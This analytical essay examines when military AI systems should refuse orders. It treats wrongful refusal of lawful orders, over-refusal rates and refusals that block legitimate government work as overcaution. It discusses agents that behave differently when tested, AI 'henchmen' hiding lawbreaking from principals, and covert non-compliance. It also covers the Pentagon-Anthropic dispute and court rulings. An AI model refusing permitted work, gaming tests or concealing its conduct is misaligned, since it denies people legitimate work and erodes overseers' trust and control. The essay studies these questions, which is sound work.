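The Thompson drone would intervene in what other people do, which is different from refusing to take part. A drone that only declined to fire would have saved nobody at My Lai, because the soldiers had rifles. An enforcer could have saved people, but only if it had authority to threaten its own side. It would also enforce whatever rules its owners gave it. Probasco and Jang see signs that senior leaders in Russia and China might use technical systems to avoid relying on lower-level soldiers. Such leaders could use an armed enforcer to make reluctant troops carry out a massacre. Probasco and Jang don't recommend giving AI more authority. They want commanders to decide deliberately which of the three roles a system will have.

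### Coups and law-following AI

A machine's refusal matters most where machines have replaced people who might have refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, cites that work and explains why obedient machines would make this easier. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Replacing them with loyal machines would weaken that safeguard.

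O'Keefe and colleagues call such machines "AI henchmen". The threat of prison can deter a human official from breaking the law, but not a machine. A henchman's main reason to obey the law would be to keep its principal, the person it works for, out of trouble. It would therefore break the law whenever the expected benefit to its principal outweighed the risk of getting caught.

As an alternative, O'Keefe and colleagues propose AI agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law. Designers would build agents for government and other high-stakes work to refuse actions that violate a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Arkin's governor depends on constraints that programmers have translated into code, but these agents would read the laws themselves and could consult lawyers in hard cases. The law would also bar agents from certain government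 posts unless they had demonstrated that they rigorously follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this restriction to the rule that generally keeps convicted felons out of the US armed forces.

The proposal is for future agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, including flying military drones and issuing commands to soldiers. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says its central innovation is to give agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. But giving an agent a legal duty doesn't ensure that its training will make it comply. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call for governments to verify, before giving agents power, that they will obey the law "even when instructed not to". That would be hard to verify for any agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

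A coup would be a difficult case even for an agent that sincerely followed the law. An order to guard the parliament building is lawful if it comes from the rightful government, and in a coup people disagree about who that is. Anyone who controlled the agent's training or its legal sources could also make it refuse the rightful government's orders.

Replacing many people with copies of one machine also removes the diversity that makes it likely some will refuse an order. O'Keefe and colleagues value a workforce that is diverse as well as imperfectly loyal. If each of 10,000 soldiers independently has a 10% chance of refusing an order, about 1,000 will refuse. If 10,000 copies of one model all respond the same way, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none will. To preserve the safeguard of diversity, a government would need systems whose errors and loyalties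 were largely independent.

### The case for obedience

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that military operations demand predictability and accountability. They use the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for a system that does something nobody programmed or anticipated and so exceeds its commander's intent. An unexpected refusal would cause similar trouble, but commanders can plan much more easily for a refusal under a rule they know and have seen tested.

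The law also relies on commanders being able to control their forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A crime under the Statute normally requires a person who acts with intent and knowledge, so a commander who misuses a machine would more likely be held responsible for his own order than for a crime by the machine. But he may need machines to stop crimes by people. Suppose he learns that some of his soldiers are shooting prisoners, and he orders a drone to destroy their machine gun. If the drone refuses to attack its own side, it protects the killers. The law requires only steps within the commander's power, as the ICRC explains in a text on command responsibility, so he might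 escape punishment even if the killings continued.

A wrongful refusal can also kill people more directly. A platoon under fire might request a strike on the house where the shots are coming from, and the system might refuse because it mistakes the gunmen for residents. The soldiers could argue with a colleague who made this mistake, but they may have no time to argue with software.

A further objection is that the developer's values could replace those of an elected government. The Pentagon raised a version of this about Claude in 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. Elected legislatures make many of the laws, while a company chooses the values in its training documents. But the law of war leaves much to judgement, such as how much harm to civilians is excessive for a given military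 gain, and whoever trains the system influences how it makes that judgement. If the government trains the system itself, the company has less influence, but the system also becomes a weaker check on the government.

An enemy could provoke refusals. If drones turn back whenever they see an ambulance, the enemy has a reason to paint ambulance markings on its fuel trucks. Human pilots can make the same mistake, but a disguise that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others until someone fixes the fault.

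### Nine right refusals and a hundred wrong ones

These arguments depend partly on how often a system's refusals would be correct. In a hypothetical example, a force gives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. Its AI system catches 90% of the unlawful orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it refuses every order it flags, it makes 9 correct refusals and about 100 wrong ones. Because unlawful orders are rare, only about 8% of its refusals are correct, even though it judges roughly 99% of all orders correctly.

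For half its refusals to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one lawful order in 1,100. The 1% rate may be optimistic, since language models have refused anywhere from almost none to almost all of the military questions in different studies. Letting the system refuse on its own could still be worthwhile, but only if stopping one unlawful order prevents more harm than blocking about 11 lawful ones causes. That may be true if the unlawful orders are for massacres and the lawful ones are for supply runs, but it is less likely if the lawful orders are for strikes that would protect soldiers under fire.

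If the system refers the flagged orders to a human reviewer who judges 95% of them correctly, the reviewer stops an average of 8.6 of the 9 unlawful orders and 5 of the 100 lawful ones. The other 95 lawful orders go ahead after a delay. As long as the delay does little harm, referral therefore keeps nearly all the benefit of stopping unlawful orders and avoids most of the harm of blocking lawful ones.

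But eleven out of twelve referrals are false alarms, so a busy reviewer might start approving every order. The reviewer might also be involved in the crime. A system could guard against both problems by refusing only the clearest cases itself and referring the rest. Suppose 5 of the 9 unlawful orders it catches are clear enough to refuse outright, and it wrongly refuses one lawful order in 10,000. The table gives the average results.

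| What the system does | Unlawful orders stopped, with a careful reviewer | Lawful orders stopped, with a careful reviewer | Unlawful orders stopped if the reviewer approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses every flagged order | 9 of 10 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Refers every flagged order | 8.6 of 10 | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Refuses the clearest cases and refers the rest | 8.8 of 10 | 6 | 5 of 10 |

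The last design resembles how the law treats soldiers, which is strictest about manifestly unlawful orders. It works only if the system can tell clear cases from doubtful ones, and an enemy could defeat it by making a lawful strike look like a massacre.

Unlawful orders might also be more common, for example during a coup. If 1,000 of the 10,000 orders were unlawful, the original system would correctly refuse 900 of them and wrongly refuse 90 lawful orders. Refusing without review would then look much better, and senior officers would be less trustworthy as reviewers. But if the system stopped waiting for review whenever it suspected a coup, enemies would have a reason to fake one.

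### When nobody can be reached

A drone that flags its order after losing contact with its operators can't refer the order to them. It has to carry on or abort, and the better choice depends on the mission. Aborting a lawful strike on a bridge may do little harm if another drone can fly the next day. Aborting the interception of an incoming missile could let the missile sink a ship, and an order to shoot it down is very likely to be lawful. The commander should therefore decide before launch what the drone will do if it flags its order while out of contact.

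Officers and lawyers can also review the order before launch. The drone then mainly has to detect whether the facts have changed, for example if refugees are now crossing the bridge. This task is narrower than judging whether an order is lawful, and engineers can test it more easily.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would allow less independence than this. They accept more autonomy for sorting intelligence, but they want a human to immediately evaluate and approve whenever a system selects and attacks targets. They summarise their model as "the system performs; the human evaluates", and admit that it may cause delays. Applied strictly, the model would rule out any attack after the link fails, so an enemy could stop every drone by jamming its communications. A drone that aborts only when it has lost contact and also detects a problem is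 harder to stop, because the enemy must both jam its communications and deceive it convincingly.

### Designs between obedience and refusal

A system can raise a concern without taking the decision away from people. The designs below differ in what they can prevent, and most need very little self-knowledge.

| Design | What the system does | Self-knowledge it needs | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
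| Warn | Raises a concern and carries on unless someone stops it | None, though metacognition would make its warnings more useful | The officer who gave the order |
| Ask for confirmation | Waits until the officer repeats the order | None, though metacognition would help it ask less often | The same officer |
| Refer upward | Waits for someone else to decide | A self-model of whom it answers to and whether it is in contact | A superior or a military lawyer |
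| Record | Stores the order and the evidence, and carries on | None | The officer, though investigators can judge the decision later |
| Abort | Stops the action itself | A self-model of what it can still stop, and how to do so safely | The machine, under conditions set in advance |

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Annett and Giordano similarly say that any signal of a malfunction must leave people time to respond before the consequences occur. A warning could also weaken an operator's legal position. Under Article 33, he can't rely on the defence of superior orders if he knew that the order was unlawful, and a specific warning about prisoners or civilians would make it harder for him to claim he didn't know. But if eleven out of twelve warnings are false, he could reasonably doubt the one he received.

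Asking an officer to confirm an order helps against mistakes but not against bad intentions. Suppose the system catches 9 unlawful orders, of which 6 are mistakes, such as wrong coordinates, and 3 are deliberate crimes. Officers who are asked to confirm may withdraw the 6 but will repeat the other 3. Referring the orders to someone else could stop all 9. It would also inform a superior, whom Article 28 requires to act if he knows that his forces are about to commit a crime. The referral should go to someone independent of the officer who gave the order, such as a lawyer in another command.

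An officer may hesitate to give an unlawful order if investigators will be able to read it, although recording the order doesn't stop it. Annett and Giordano want a continuous archive of what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators told it. The system shouldn't keep this archive itself, because O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI henchman might hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, to give the principal plausible deniability. Separate software could keep the archive and prevent the officer from deleting it. Recording takes no authority away from anyone, so it can be combined with any of the other designs.

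Aborting requires the most information about the machine's own condition. A drone that turns back must check whether it has enough fuel to get home, and a missile that diverts from a bridge must avoid hitting a village instead. The machine doesn't need introspection, experiences or even an idea of itself as an agent to do this.

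## How have governments and courts treated machine self-awareness and refusal?

Officials who write rules for military AI have to describe it in terms that someone can check, and most have done this by describing what a weapon does. Only a few official texts mention self-awareness, usually without defining it, and the decision in the main legal dispute so far over a model's refusals did not rely on the concept.

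### What official definitions count

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomy unusually strictly. Its doctrine note *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent. If an officer ordered a bridge destroyed to stop a column of tanks, a system that understood the intent might spare the bridge once the tanks had turned back. The note described such systems as in effect self-aware, with a human level of situational understanding. It called systems that merely followed rules "automated", however complicated the rules. The comparison with human pilots suggests that "self-aware" here meant that a system understood the battlefield more than that it had a model of itself.

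Under this definition, a weapon could choose its own targets and still not count as autonomous. The ministry could therefore promise not to build autonomous weapons without greatly limiting what it could build. It kept the definition in 2017, and the following year a House of Lords committee complained that it differed from those used by other governments. In its 2022 policy, the ministry instead asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

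The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The system's designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and must test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

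China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons lists five characteristics of an unacceptable system: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to do more than people expected. The last comes closest to the fear of a self-aware machine, but a system can gain abilities without being aware that it has gained them.

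China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take control from people. The framework covers AI in general and is not a weapons rule. An inspector could look for a system copying itself to another server, but it is much less clear how to detect self-awareness, because the 2024 text doesn't define it.

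Suppose a drone searches an area for radars and attacks any it finds without asking, though its operators can recall it at any time.

| Text | What the classification depends on | How it would treat the drone |
|---|---|---|
| UK note, 2011 | Whether the system understands intent and situations as a person would | Automated |
| UK policy, 2022 | Whether people are suitably involved | Acceptable if people set suitable limits on the search |
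| US directive, 2023 | Whether it selects and attacks targets without further intervention | Autonomous, and probably subject to approval by senior officials |
| Chinese paper, 2022 | Whether it has the five characteristics | Probably acceptable, because operators can stop it |

If engineers gave the drone a detailed self-model and its behaviour stayed the same, none of these answers would change, except perhaps the first.

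### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for work such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

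In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered the Pentagon to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The company also said giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

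Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide whether an autonomous weapon works. Both could agree that it should work before anyone fields it, which the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are meant to ensure. But the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a contract for all lawful uses would have let the Pentagon put Claude in one over Anthropic's objections. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

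He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations, under two laws, are dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

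Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He was therefore worried mainly about what Anthropic might do to Claude, and much less about what Claude might decide for itself.

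### Michael's argument about Claude's "soul"

After Anthropic sued, Michael told CNBC that the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". He said they could "pollute the supply chain" and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour, Gizmodo reported. The word "soul" came from a guiding document known as the "Soul overview", which a user discovered in late 2025. Anthropic published the full document in January as Claude's constitution.

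Michael also said Anthropic believed that Claude had a 20% chance of being sentient. Marcus replied that the figure was the model's own answer. When asked for the probability that it was conscious, Claude Opus 4.6 had given answers of 15% to 20% under various prompts. Amodei had declined to endorse those numbers, saying that Anthropic didn't know whether its models were conscious or even what that would mean.

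Marcus compared the claim to Blake Lemoine's belief that Google's earlier model LaMDA was sentient. Every large language model has learned from what people say about consciousness, so all of them can sound conscious. Marcus argued that if sentience made a model a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon would have to stop using all language models instead of singling out Anthropic.

That is a good answer to the argument from sentience. It works less well against the argument from "baked in" preferences, which Marcus also rejects because every company builds in guardrails. Companies train their models differently, and a buyer can reasonably prefer one model's guardrails to another's, but the buyer should compare how the models behave. On the US Army veterans' questions described earlier, the public version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused less than half as often as GPT-5.2. That result doesn't describe Claude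 Gov, but it gives no reason to think Anthropic's models are unusually obstructive.

The 20% figure adds nothing to Michael's case. Claude's training could make it decline to help design a missile even if it had no experiences, and the designers would lose nothing if it had experiences but did everything they asked.

Refusal is also an unlikely cause of bad body armour. An engineer who gets a refusal knows to use another tool. Claude would make the armour worse only by giving bad advice that nobody caught, which would be either an ordinary failure or covert non-compliance. Gizmodo's account of the interview contains no example of either.

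### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the first of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

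That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she did not see how stubborn bargaining could lead to sabotage.

The technical evidence also went against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model doesn't change on its own, and to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

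The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". This is a more serious worry than remote interference, because a test can miss behaviour that it doesn't trigger. But tests can miss such behaviour in other companies' models too. The government also offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate, and it had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

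Lin gave little weight to the one recorded case of refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or carelessly.

Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

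### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

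On 25 September a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Unlike the first law, the second covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as a way to constrain military operations, even though the company has no access to the model after deployment. The majority could therefore accept Lin's reading of the first law and still uphold the designation under the second.

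Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it and so require malice, but the majority disagreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law required the same malicious intent as the first. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" support her reading more clearly than "extract data" does, since a supplier can extract data without meaning harm.

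The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. According to Steptoe, it relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's claim that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break Claude's terms of use. On that evidence, the majority found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

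This evidence is thin. The agency was apparently the CDC, which was using a commercial model with safeguards that Claude Gov lacks. Its experience shows that trained refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is little help in predicting whether Claude Gov would fail in combat. Declining one prompt is also different from shutting down. The evidence about the operation is disputed too. In what seems to be the same incident, the California court found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had "questioned" a use of Claude. The court also found that nobody had identified any attempt to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

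The fear is reasonable, because some models decline harmless military questions over words such as "engage", and a commander can't list every phrase that might trigger a refusal. But the record doesn't show that Claude is more prone to this than its competitors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

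The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought Hegseth had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between that criticism and the designation, which it attributed to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Michael's memo refers to both the criticism and the refusal, so it doesn't settle which motivated the designation.

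### After the rulings

The California ruling still blocks the first designation, but the second designation lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts. Contractors don't have to remove Claude unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they may still be able to use it in unrelated work. In mid-October Steptoe reported that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

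On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict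 with California improve Anthropic's chances.

### Why trained refusal was enough

Awareness seems to have played no part in either court's reasoning. The grounds Lin took from Michael's memo were about Anthropic's access to its model, its contract terms and its conduct. The law firms' accounts of the D.C. Circuit's decision describe findings about training and past refusals, but none about whether Claude has a self-model or experiences.

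The D.C. Circuit's reading would also apply to a system with no self-awareness. A company might sell the Pentagon a planning program with a built-in filter like Arkin's ethical governor, which could stop an operation without being self-aware. If ordinary training and guardrails can count as "manipulation", as the analysis on Mondaq concludes, then so could the filter. The Pentagon would have much less reason to object to a planner that had a detailed model of itself but carried out every lawful order.

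The courts differed on how much the distinction between open refusal and covert non-compliance matters. Lin read the first law as depending heavily on whether a supplier announces its limits or hides them, while the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can be a risk under the second law even if it has been completely open. The former officials warned that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

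Companies could also respond by keeping the safeguards but saying less about them. That would make their systems harder to command, because officers could no longer plan for the refusals.
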